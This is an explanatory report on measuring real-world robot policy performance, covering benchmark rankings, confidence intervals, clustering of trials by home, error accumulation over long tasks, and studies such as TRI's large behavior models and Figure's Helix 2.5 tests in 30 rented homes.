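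*RoboArena* (2025) proposes comparing policies on real robots by having many sites test them under their own varied conditions, with a central system combining the results. The alternative, giving every laboratory the same robot, table, objects and lighting, is difficult to arrange and maintain.

According to the explainer site Deep Paper, the policies run on remote servers. The central server assigns policies to a site without revealing their names, so a tester can't favour a famous developer. The tester watches the competing policies control the robot, records successes and failures, and writes comments. The system also keeps video of the trials.

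Sites choose different tasks, so raw success rates would be misleading. A policy that one site tested on picking up a coin would look worse than one that another site tested on pushing a large box. RoboArena therefore extends the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning paired comparisons into a ranking, to take account of task difficulty. The basic model gives each policy a rating, and the difference between two ratings determines how often one policy should beat the other. On the Elo scale familiar from chess, the probability that A beats B is:

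P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

In June 2026, The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reported that Spirit AI's model had scored 1,924 and NVIDIA's had scored 1,881. NVIDIA had held first place for two days. If the usual Elo scale applies, a 43-point lead means that Spirit's model would win about 56% of direct comparisons, which is a modest advantage.

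It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that a tournament suits robotics because it reduces the number of expensive trials. Testers also set varied tasks, which makes it harder to tailor a policy to the test. But the ratings are purely relative. If two policies drop almost everything, one will still rank above the other, and a warehouse manager can't work out from a rating of 1,924 how many items the robot would drop.

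PhAIL, another test on real hardware, is designed for that manager. Its developers argue that existing benchmarks focus on household tasks, while commercial users want to know a robot's throughput, reliability and consistency over hundreds of runs of the same operation.

Real-robot rankings can also help to check simulations. NVIDIA reports that policies rank in much the same order on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, as on RoboArena. This is useful evidence, though NVIDIA built RoboLab and some of the policies tested on it. The agreement supports RoboLab's ranking more than its success rates. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, completed 27 of 420 RoboLab trials in one category and 1 of 220 in another, but the similar rankings don't show that π0 would fail as often on a real robot.

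### Why one ranking is not enough

*RoboColosseum* (2026), a distributed test on real robots, found that the models' ranking depended on the robot and the type of evaluation. General-purpose AI agents that had not been adapted to the task could compete with specialised vision-language-action models, while fine-tuned policies did well on some tasks and robots and badly on others. A high place on one leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that a model is good at robotics in general.

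Rankings would differ somewhat even if every test were sound. Which models do best on a test depends partly on luck, and a model that enters many tests has more chances to do badly in one. To see how much a ranking depends on particular test sites, *RoboColosseum* repeatedly split the sites into two groups and ranked the models separately on each. Benchmarks also measure different abilities. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra did better on RobotWorld's spatial tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better on tasks that required continuous balance or good timing.

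An overall score can hide such differences. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) tested four general-purpose models on RoboColiseum, a different benchmark with a similar name. Three beat every listed robot policy at both following instructions and spatial reasoning, but all four scored lower on general manipulation than on either of those skills. A forecaster interested in laundry should give the manipulation score more weight than the total.

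Even two scores for the same model on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that different teams testing GPT-6 Astra on the RoboDojo benchmark gave it different sources of knowledge about the tasks and allowed it different numbers of actions. In another system, adding a memory of earlier attempts improved the results substantially, though the planning model and the VLA stayed the same. Because a score depends on the whole setup, a jump from one year to the next may come from the supporting software or from more generous rules.

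The most useful benchmark for a forecast about a particular job is usually the one whose tasks and conditions are closest to that job. Agreement among several such benchmarks would be much stronger evidence than a first-place result on one.

### The Humanoid Olympics

Holson published his "Humanoid Olympic Games" in September 2025 and demonstrated the tasks himself. The list had 15 tasks in five events, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each. In the laundry event, for example, a robot could win bronze by folding an inside-out T-shirt, silver by turning a sock inside out, and gold by turning a dress shirt the right way out and hanging it up.

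Holson intended the list partly as a forecast. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he said he had expected robots to do some bronze tasks within a month or two and silver and gold tasks over the next six months. He thought the hardest might take a year to a year and a half. On 22 December 2025, less than four months after the list appeared, Physical Intelligence announced that it had done most of the tasks.

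The company claimed gold in three events and silver in the other two. Its robot went through a self-closing door, unlocked a lock with a key and washed a greasy pan. It could not attempt the gold laundry task because its gripper was too wide for the shirt's sleeve. It also could not peel an orange with its gripper. The company gave it a metal tool for this, but did not count the result because the tool broke the rules.

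This probably explains why published totals differ. Scientific American credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks, while Understanding AI credits it with 10. The company's page describes 10 successes within the rules, and the orange would be the eleventh.

The entries also departed from the original tasks in smaller ways. In Holson's demonstration, a person handed over the key, whereas the robot picked it up from a table. Some of the robots were fixed in place, though Holson had meant the tasks for mobile ones. Physical Intelligence argues that a mobile base would not make those tasks harder, and it also repeated the key task on a mobile robot. According to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*, the company says that all the videos show autonomous operation.

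Holson thought that using a key or spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but the robot did both without them, using cameras and simple grippers. A camera near the gripper showed the knife bending and the bread squashing, which apparently gave the policy enough information about force. This is good evidence that such tasks don't require better touch sensors. The speed of the result led Holson to shorten his timeline for home robots.

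These results are much weaker evidence that robots can do useful housework. The policies completed the whole task in 52% of attempts on average, and Understanding AI reports that they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. Physical Intelligence says it had not done everything it could to raise the success rate, so more work would probably have improved it.

In January 2026 Holson released a harder list, General Robots' *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Its tasks include cleaning up a large ketchup spill with a sponge and leaving no residue, hammering a nail until its head is flush with the wood, winding up and throwing a yo-yo, and making a bed. Several require speed or strength as well as precision. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the tasks.

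The contrast with the first list suggests that the new tasks are harder, but entry is voluntary, and companies have little reason to announce failed attempts. Companies may also do similar work without submitting it. Figure, for example, has reported robots making beds in unfamiliar homes, though not as an answer to Holson's challenge. The lack of medals is therefore weaker evidence that robots can't do the tasks than a low score on a benchmark that every entrant has to complete.

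### One success or thousands

A robot can win a medal with one successful take. If attempts are independent, a policy that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes. The video of that success would look the same as one from a policy that almost never fails. A policy with a 52% success rate would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five takes.

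In a job, by contrast, every failure counts. A robot with a 52% success rate would complete ten attempts in a row about once in 700 tries. Packing 1,000 boxes a day, it would fail on about 480, and even a 99% success rate would leave ten for a person to fix. How serious a failure was would depend on whether it left a box with a crooked flap or dropped one in front of a forklift.

A medal is still useful to a forecaster because it shows that a particular robot and policy can do the task at least once. In Epoch's terms, it could help move a task out of the early research stage. To reach "validated in lab", robots would also have to do the task with reasonable reliability, but a winning video doesn't show how many takes failed.

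## How many trials does it take to know a robot's success rate?

Even when a company counts every attempt, the success rate it reports is only an estimate. A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials has a measured rate of 90%, but it might succeed in 15 of the next 20 without having changed.

### What 18 out of 20 means

A 95% confidence interval is a range of long-run success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. Someone who calculated such an interval after each of many experiments would capture the true rate about 95% of the time. One standard version, the Wilson interval, includes every rate p for which

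|measured rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of trials. The square root is the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one. For 18 successes in 20 trials, a true rate of 70% only just qualifies. The square root comes to 10.2 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 20 points, which is the gap between 70% and 90%. At the other end the limit is about 97%. The robot might therefore fail three times in ten or three times in a hundred.

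| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many trials, which gets expensive on real robots. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 60 trials per setting as the usual range.

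A small improvement takes many more trials to detect than a big one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a policy that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 80% of the time, a researcher needs fewer than 40 trials of each. If the better policy succeeds only 60% of the time, the researcher needs nearly 400 of each.

### When the robot never fails

A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty. If a robot fails with probability f on each trial, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − f)^n. This chance is 5% when f is about 3/n. So after n trials with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

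Twenty trials without a failure only show that a robot's failure rate is below about 15%. Generalist's robot folded 86 T-shirts in a row, which puts its failure rate below about 3.5%. Establishing 99% reliability takes about 300 trials without a failure, and 99.9% takes about 3,000, or about 4,700 if the robot fails once. For a household chore that takes four minutes, 3,000 trials would take 200 hours of robot time, plus the time needed to reset between trials.

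Factory tasks are shorter, so large tests are more practical there. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports PIABOT Robotics' claim that its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at a major Chinese electronics manufacturer, an average of one task every 12.6 seconds. By the rule of three, the failure rate was below about 0.13%, so the trial was slightly too small to establish a 99.9% success rate. A robot that averaged three errors per shift would still complete about one shift in twenty without an error.

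This calculation assumes that PIABOT would have published the result however the trial went. Suppose instead that the robot averages one error per shift and the company runs five one-shift trials. The robot has a 37% chance of a clean shift each time, so the company has a 90% chance of getting at least one to announce. The result also depends on what counted as an error and whether anyone helped the robot, neither of which Xinhua reports.

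One shift at one station can't show how the robot would perform with parts from a different supplier, sunlight from a different angle or grippers worn down over a month. Xinhua notes that reflections and dust can disrupt a robot's perception and that continuous operation strains its components. The 2,283 tasks provide plenty of evidence about that day, but it is only one day. If half of all days were bad, the trial would have had an even chance of falling on a good one. Twenty clean shifts on different days would be much more informative, though even then as many as 14% of days could be bad.

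Still, if the company's account is accurate, the trial is better evidence about that station than any benchmark score, because it tested the only work the factory needs the robot to do there.

### Trials in the same home

The formulas so far assume that trials are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Trials in the same home usually aren't independent. If the bedroom is dark or the sofa is the same colour as the toys, the robot will probably struggle every time. Trials on the same day share conditions too. A camera knocked out of position in the morning can spoil every trial until the evening.

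The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each home, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two trials in the same home. ρ is 0 if the home makes no difference, and 1 if the robot always succeeds in some homes and always fails in the rest. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

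Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, in 30 unfamiliar homes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). If all the trials were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would be about 52% to 61%. But the robots used whatever sofas, beds and folding surfaces each home already had, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), so results from the same home are probably somewhat correlated.

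If Figure ran 14 trials in each home and ρ was 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 2.3. The 420 trials would then give as much information as about 183 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 49–64%.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. It would mean that the robot's success rate in a given home typically differed from its average by about 16 percentage points, which seems plausible for homes with different furniture and lighting. Results for each home would allow a proper estimate of ρ. If ρ were 1, the highest possible value, the test would be only as informative as 30 independent trials, and the interval would be about 39% to 74%. Even the low end is far above the 9% that Figure reports for a version of the policy without pretraining, so clustering can't explain the gap between the two versions.

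A tester who wants a more precise figure should usually add homes before adding trials in each home. With ρ = 0.1, 420 trials would be worth about 82 independent trials if spread across 10 homes, and about 323 if spread across 105. At the same ρ, even an unlimited number of trials in 30 homes would be worth no more than 300 independent trials.

### How errors add up over a long task

A success rate also depends on how much of a job the tester counts as one trial. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a four-minute run in which a humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher. Figure counts 61 actions in the run, such as opening the dishwasher and stacking items in cabinets. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, and all 61 had to succeed, the robot would finish the task in about 54% of attempts (0.99^61).

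To finish the washing-up 90% of the time, the robot would need 99.83% reliability on each action, or about one failure in 580 actions. To finish 99% of the time, it could fail only about once in 6,000 actions. A robot that succeeds at picking up a plate 99% of the time may therefore still be far from doing the washing-up dependably.

Recovery changes this a great deal. A robot that drops a spoon can often pick it up again. If each action goes wrong with probability f, and the robot puts right a share r of its errors, its chance of completing k actions is:

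(1 − f(1 − r))^k

With 61 actions and a 1% error rate per action, a robot finishes about 74% of the time if it recovers from half its errors, and about 94% if it recovers from nine in ten. Recovering from nine in ten errors helps as much as cutting the error rate per action from 1% to 0.1%. Figure says its dishwasher run included "implicit error recovery", so the 54% calculated without recovery is not an estimate of how often that robot succeeds.

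The formula is too simple because recovery takes time and some errors, such as smashing a glass, can't be undone. Errors also tend to cause more errors. If the robot puts a plate down crookedly, the plate may be in a position that was rare in the training data, which makes the next grasp more likely to fail. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists such compounding errors among the main problems for robots in service.

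A robot also has to notice that something has gone wrong before it can recover. Agia developed monitors that warn of a likely failure when they detect inconsistent behaviour or a lack of progress, without training on examples of past failures. For long tasks, he proposes choosing the sequence of actions with the highest estimated chance of success as a whole. This could favour a slower route over one with an early shortcut that makes a later step difficult.

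Figure gives neither a success rate nor a number of attempts for the dishwasher task. If the filmed run was the only attempt, we can apply the rule of three to its 61 actions and conclude that fewer than about 5% of actions go wrong in a way the robot can't fix. We can't conclude this if the run was the best of many attempts.

### How the Toyota Research Institute tested its policies

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by the TRI LBM Team at the Toyota Research Institute, describes one of the most careful evaluations of robot policies so far. The team pretrained large behavior models, the institute's name for robot foundation models, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and compared them with single-task policies in about 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials.

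Each policy got 50 trials on each real task in each set of conditions, and usually 200 in simulation. Before each real trial, the tester arranged the objects to match a reference picture laid over the live camera image. All the policies attempted the same arrangement in random order before the tester moved on to the next. This prevented a change in daylight, for example, from favouring one policy. The tester did not know which policy was controlling the robot.

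Testers also answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple, and these answers gave the task progress score. Other people then checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials, including some from earlier rounds of the work. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases and with the answers to individual questions in 6.3%. An error of 2.3% hardly matters when the success rate is near 50%, but a test meant to establish 99.9% reliability would need much more accurate scoring.

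The fine-tuned models generally beat the single-task policies and needed much less data to learn a new task. On one real task, setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations made more progress than a single-task policy trained on all of them. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained models did not consistently beat the single-task policies.

The fine-tuned model's advantage was easiest to see in unfamiliar conditions. Of 16 simulated tasks that had been in the pretraining data, it was clearly better on only three under normal conditions, but on ten when the team changed things like the lighting, colours and camera positions.

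There were exceptions. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 trials, worse than the single-task policy. In 89 of those trials, the robot never moved from its starting position.

The success rates don't show how reliable robots are in general. TRI LBM Team deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for about 50% success, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that level. Seemingly minor rules also affected the rates. Robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation, although one would expect the task to be easier in simulation. The simulator stopped each attempt at a fixed time, while the human testers let the robot continue. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real trials, their success rate fell to a level similar to the simulator's.

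The study's intervals don't include the variation that comes from training, which involves chance, so the same data and method can produce a better or worse policy the next time. After the tests, the team also discovered that it had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so it ran a smaller check in simulation. There, the mistake made little difference in normal conditions, but the corrected model did better in changed ones.

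Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues write on the study's project page that 50 trials usually give a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. This is a good reason to be sceptical when a new model beats an old one by five points in a few dozen trials. The team has since released the result of every trial in *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026), so other researchers can redo the statistics.

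### Deciding when to stop

Because trials are expensive, a tester will be tempted to stop as soon as the new policy is ahead, or to run a few more if the result is unclear. Both practices make an ordinary statistical test more likely to find a difference that doesn't exist. For example, if a test has a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equally good policies, checking the results at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant one raises that chance to about 14%.

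Sequential tests let the tester check the results after every trial without increasing the risk of a false discovery. In STEP, a version by Snyder and colleagues, the tester first sets the acceptable risk and the maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, one for each policy, the number of successes so far determines whether the tester declares one policy better or continues. The thresholds are strict enough to keep the risk over the whole experiment within the chosen limit. If the tester reaches the maximum without a clear winner, the test ends without a verdict.

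The experiment can therefore end early when the difference is large, which leaves more time for close comparisons. Snyder and colleagues report that STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods. In one comparison across several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated trials.

The Toyota team also used a sequential test for its success rates. That test works only for results that are either a success or a failure, so the team used a conventional test to compare task progress scores. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) addresses how to compare policies on more than success or failure.

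Most of the published advice on evaluation takes little effort to follow. The tester should fix the definition of success and the stopping rule in advance, give each policy the same starting conditions in random order, and hide which policy is running. The tester should also report the number of trials and an interval along with the percentage, and describe how the trials were spread over places and days.

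Even a narrow interval applies only to conditions like those of the test. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, point out that a robot's performance can change unpredictably when it is used in different conditions. If a robot succeeds in 2,970 of 3,000 trials in one kitchen, we know its success rate there to within about half a percentage point, but we have learned very little about how it would do in another kitchen.

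## Do robots still succeed in new places and with new objects?

A robot can cope with one kind of novelty and fail at another. Suppose that a robot has learned to fold towels in one laundry. Transfer could then mean any of four things:

- New objects of a known kind: it folds a thicker towel than any in its training data.
- New places: it folds towels on a bed in a house it has never entered.
- New tasks: it hangs a towel on a rail, which nobody has trained it to do.
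- New robot bodies: the same policy folds towels with a different arm and gripper.

Several kinds of novelty usually occur together. An unfamiliar home, for example, also contains unfamiliar towels. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) adds that transfer depends partly on common sense. A robot in a new bedroom has to grasp a shirt it has never seen and also work out that the shirt belongs in the laundry basket rather than on the bed.

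### Why factories need less transfer than homes

Rivière and Denain accept that some factories don't need transfer. The owner can collect training data at the workstation and then use the policy there for years. A warehouse that keeps changing its stock needs transfer to new objects, but usually not the other three kinds.

For most of Holson's household challenges, Physical Intelligence used up to nine hours of robot data per task. If a robot needed nine hours of demonstrations in every home before it could fold laundry there, the demonstrations would take as long as about six months of folding for a person who spends 20 minutes a week on it. As 凤凰网 observes, selling the robot would then be only the start of the training work.

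### π0.5 and the hundred homes

Developers had mostly tested earlier VLAs, including Physical Intelligence's π0, in surroundings that closely matched the training data. In April 2025 the company tested π0.5 only in homes that were not in the training data. The model controlled mobile robots with arms, which put dishes in the sink, made beds and cleared bedroom floors.

The training data included about 400 hours from the same type of mobile robot. The company added recordings from stationary arms in many other homes, data from other robots, and images and text from the web. People also talked a robot through some chores one step at a time.

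On full cleaning tasks π0.5 scored 83%. This is a task progress score, so the robot finished the whole job less often than that.

The robots would have made some mistakes even in familiar homes, so the 83% alone doesn't show how much the unfamiliar homes lowered their performance. To estimate how well they could do in homes that weren't new to them, Physical Intelligence trained a comparison model on the same sources plus data from the test homes. π0.5 improved steadily as the company added training homes, and with about 100 of them it came close to the comparison model.

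Most of π0.5's remaining failures therefore probably had little to do with the homes being new. This is good evidence of transfer to new places, and better than a high success rate without a comparison. But two models can match because both make the same mistakes, and Physical Intelligence says that π0.5 "often makes mistakes". The company also wasn't aiming for high dexterity. A plate can land almost anywhere in a sink, but a key has to enter a lock within a millimetre or so, and a policy might lose much more accuracy with the key in a new house.

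The company tested transfer to new objects separately, by telling the robot to put particular objects into a drawer, including kinds that were not in the robot data. π0.5 succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 74% for a version trained without the web data. The web pictures and text apparently helped the robot recognise unfamiliar objects. On the full cleaning tasks, removing the web data made almost no difference. The drawer task is much simpler than cleaning a room, so the 94% doesn't mean that unfamiliar objects are easier than familiar ones.

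Removing the data from stationary arms in other homes lowered success more, from 94% to 31% on the drawer task and from 83% to 57% on cleaning. Training on data from a variety of homes seems to have helped the robots even when a different type of robot collected the data.

### An outside test at the University of Pennsylvania

For *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab tested a version of the older π0 in their own kitchen. They used a standard robot arm with one camera on its wrist and another at its side. The model was fine-tuned for this type of arm, but the researchers gave it no data from their kitchen and didn't calibrate the cameras.

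They then improvised more than 300 trials, moving objects and cameras and looking for cases where the robot might fail. Average task progress was 42.3%. When picking things up and putting them somewhere else, the robot made 38.4% progress but completed only 24% of attempts. On two coffee machines, it made 8% progress.

The researchers call these trials a "vibe check" and warn that they are not a comprehensive evaluation. Because the team looked for difficult cases, the model may score higher than 42.3% on an ordinary mix of requests. The trials are still a useful check on the developer's own demonstrations, because the developer did not choose the tasks.

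Some of the successes were impressive. The robot picked up a transparent bottle using ordinary colour images, and found a yellow toy fish lying on a colourful board game. It also kept working while people walked about behind it. But it never succeeded in pouring from an unfamiliar glass teapot, and it failed every attempt at one task when the background was unfamiliar.

Other failures probably had little to do with the kitchen being new. The robot misjudged heights, so when it tried to put a bottle into a bowl, it pushed the bowl along the table instead of lifting the bottle over the rim. It also took hold of a drawer handle and froze. The researchers explain that most training images of a gripper on a handle come from moments when nothing is moving. The policy has no memory of its previous actions, so it tends to stay still when it gets a similar image.

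We can't tell how many failures came from the new setting, because nobody trained a comparison model in the Pennsylvania kitchen. Some came from the hardware, such as a gripper that could not hold the teapot firmly. The test is evidence of modest transfer, because π0 could often reach for the right object in a new place but usually did not finish the job. GRASP Lab still considers it a major step that a laboratory could download somebody else's policy and get 20–50% success on simple tasks.

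### When a familiar scene changes slightly

The Pennsylvania team also found that a small change in the wording of an instruction could make the robot fail, even with the same room and objects. When told to "close the toilet", it wandered about and never closed the toy toilet in front of it, but it succeeded every time when asked to "close the white lid of the toilet".

The robot picked up marker pens when its instruction was a string of random letters. Marker pens make up about one in six objects in the fine-tuning data, so the policy apparently defaults to common training behaviour when it can't interpret the words. Success in a scene with only one obvious task is therefore weak evidence that a robot understood the request, as Jiang and colleagues' audit of LIBERO also suggested.

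The team next covered the robot's cameras, running four trials for each arrangement. With both cameras clear, the robot put a pink object into a bowl every time. With the wrist camera covered, it froze and failed all four trials. With the side camera covered partway through, it succeeded twice.

Four trials are few, but they can still reveal a large effect. If covering the wrist camera had no effect, four successes in one group and four failures in the other would happen only about 3% of the time. If covering the side camera had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would happen about 43% of the time. So the robot almost certainly depends on its wrist camera, while the apparent effect of covering the side camera could easily be luck. A smear of butter on the wrist lens might stop such a robot, even in a kitchen where it had worked for months.

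The robot also did much worse when the object was hidden. In sets of 12 trials, it found a toy pineapple in one of several open boxes 67% of the time and in a drawer 25% of the time. It never found the pineapple under a cloth, because it did not lift the cloth to look underneath, as tidying a real home often requires.

The Toyota Research Institute's experiments suggest that pretraining helps robots handle such changes. But π0 also had broad pretraining and still struggled with them, so pretraining doesn't fully solve the problem.

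### Helix 2.5 in thirty rented homes

On 17 September 2026 Figure published the largest of these tests. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where humanoids running its new model, Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Helix 02, the model Figure used for its dishwasher run, had needed data from the place where it would work.

Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. It then fine-tuned the model separately for each of the three chores, using data from places other than the 30 homes. Figure used one fixed version of each resulting policy in all 30 homes.

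The robots used the furniture in each home, but Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding. It had kept these objects out of the fine-tuning data, and had an AI model and then a person check for overlap. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels in a heap or messed up the bed, with no set arrangement.

According to Infobae, Figure fixed the scoring rules before it started:

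- For the living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy.
- For the towels, it had to fold each one so that the four corners came within about an inch of each other, taking no more than three minutes per towel. A trial counted as a success only if all four towels ended up folded in the basket.
- For the bed, it had to bring two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and smooth the duvet out, with a minute for each pillow and each side.

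Trials received no partial credit, and if a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. Figure also says the evaluation was blind and that the company did not use results from the 30 homes to choose which version of a policy to test.

PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces the counts from Figure's chart. The last column is for policies with the same design and fine-tuning data but no pretraining on Index.

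| Task | Helix 2.5 | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Make the bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Fold the towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Put away the toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

The success rate without pretraining is 9% in Figure's text and most press reports, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%. The company apparently calculated its claimed 522% improvement from the rounded rates of 9% and 56%. Calculated from the counts, the improvement is 577%. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

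The toy task has the lowest score mainly because it has the most parts. If the robot's chances with each toy were independent, 40% success on 14 toys would mean about 94% success on each toy. The same calculation gives about 89% for each towel, and about 81% for each toy with the policy that had no pretraining. The eightfold improvement on the whole toy task therefore corresponds to cutting the failure rate per toy from about 19% to 6%.

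Figure's robots worked at uneven speeds. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a Chinese report on Figure's videos, describes one robot that tidied a living room in about a minute and a half and another that spent more than five minutes on four towels. In the living room video, a person handed the robot its basket, a small help that viewers might miss.

### What the 56% supports

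The test gives strong evidence that pretraining on Index helps. Figure changed only the pretraining between the two sets of policies, and the pretrained ones did much better on all three chores. The test is also good evidence that a humanoid trained on a chore can complete it in an unfamiliar home more often than not. But these are the company's own results, and Gulf News notes that they have had no independent peer review.

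Figure's results don't show how much the unfamiliar homes lowered the robots' success rate. Figure did not report results for a version of Helix 2.5 trained in the same 30 homes, which would have been equivalent to Physical Intelligence's comparison model. Some of the 183 failures might have happened even in familiar homes, because folding a towel to within an inch is difficult.

The closest comparison between new and familiar places is Figure's claim that Helix 2.5, working in new homes and with half as much task data, matched the success rate Helix 02 had at a single familiar site. But the two models were also pretrained differently, so Helix 2.5 might do much better still in a home where it had trained.

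Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its head of AI, Corey Lynch, emphasised that the robot had succeeded at least once in every home. It could have done so even if some of the homes were very difficult for it. There were 14 trials per home on average, and a robot with a 20% chance of success on each trial would succeed at least once in 14 trials about 96% of the time.

The objects may also have been less new than the homes. Figure checked them against its fine-tuning data, but people have uploaded more than 16 million videos to Index, and some could easily show the same mass-produced toys. According to 凤凰网, no single test chore made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data, but 1.9% of 16 million videos would be about 300,000. The robots had probably benefited from training on many videos of people making beds.

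The rented homes might also be easier than occupied ones. A family's living room may have charging cables between the sofa cushions, Lego on the carpet, and children who move things while the robot is working. Figure's result supports transfer to new homes for three chores under fairly realistic conditions, but it doesn't justify applying the 56% to cooking or to occupied homes.

### New tasks and new bodies

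Neither π0.5 nor Helix 2.5 shows that robots can do new tasks. Figure had trained its robots on all three chores, and Physical Intelligence says acquiring new skills was not the goal of π0.5. The trials with coffee machines in Pennsylvania came closer to testing this. The robot made some progress on closing the lid of the capsule machine, which resembles closing other lids, but none on putting in a capsule. It could sometimes reuse a familiar movement on a new appliance, but it could not work out how to make coffee.

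Having to train household robots separately for each chore may not be a serious limitation if they transfer well to new homes. A company could then train a robot to iron once and sell that skill to every customer. Poor transfer to new homes would be much more expensive, because the company would have to pay for training again with every sale.

Skills learned on one robot body are still hard to transfer to another. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this "incredibly difficult" in introducing its Gemini Robotics 2 model. But data from one body can help train another. When Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 without the data it had collected from other types of robot for π0, the model's success rate fell from 83% to 67% on cleaning and from 94% to 49% on the drawer task.

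Helix 2.5 goes further, because its pretraining data shows people rather than robots. Learning from such data is hard, according to Physical Intelligence, which has also fine-tuned π0.5 on recordings of people. People and robots look and move differently, so a robot can't simply copy what it sees. The rise from 8% to 56% is therefore also evidence that a humanoid can learn from data showing people.

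In each of these cases, though, the policy also trained on data for the type of robot that would run it. The results suggest that a company can reuse much of its old data for a new robot, but they don't show that an existing policy will work without training on data for that robot.

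## How reliable are robots at work, and how reliable must they be?

A robot that stays at one workstation rarely has to transfer its skills to new situations, but it has to repeat its task for months, and someone has to step in whenever it fails. Whether it is worth having depends on how often it fails, how long each failure takes to fix and how much work it does between failures.

### Measuring a robot in service

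Demonstrations show "peak performance, not repeatability", according to TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime*. They usually end before anyone could measure what a plant manager most needs to know:

- Interventions per hour: how often a person has to help.
- Mean time between failures: the robot's total running time divided by its number of failures.
- Time to recover: how long it takes to get the robot working again, including the time before anyone notices the failure.
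- Output per shift: how many acceptable units the robot finishes, after all the stops.

Mean time between failures and time to recover together determine how much of the time the robot is available for work:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + time to recover)

A robot that runs for an hour between failures and takes five minutes to recover is available about 92% of the time. If it takes someone half an hour to notice each failure, the robot's availability falls to 63%.

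Dividing a robot's cycle time by its failure rate gives the average time between failed attempts. A robot with a 98% success rate fails about once every 63 minutes if its cycle takes 76 seconds, and about once every 31 minutes if its cycle takes 37.5 seconds. To average one failure in a 40-hour week, the robot with the 76-second cycle would need a success rate of about 99.95%.

Engineers often reserve "mean time between failures" for breakdowns, such as a burnt-out motor. A robot can run for weeks without a breakdown and still misplace a part every hour, so the figure means little unless the company reporting it states what it counted as a failure.

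Measuring output can also show when a robot is moving too fast. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* measured how quickly the company's humanoids handled packages, including any time spent resetting the system. When Figure sped up the policy's movements by 50%, the robots handled packages faster than in the demonstrations they had learned from. Beyond 50%, the movements became imprecise, the system needed frequent resets, and output fell.

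### What companies report from the field

Most published field results come from the companies that make or use the robots. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* and BMW Group describe the same pilot at a car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The Chinese company Xiaomi tests humanoids in its own car factory, and TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) and Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce* report its announcements. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* covers humanoids from another Chinese company, Leju, at the bearing maker ZhaoFeng Mechanical. Rivière and Denain collected the figures for DYNA's laundry robots.

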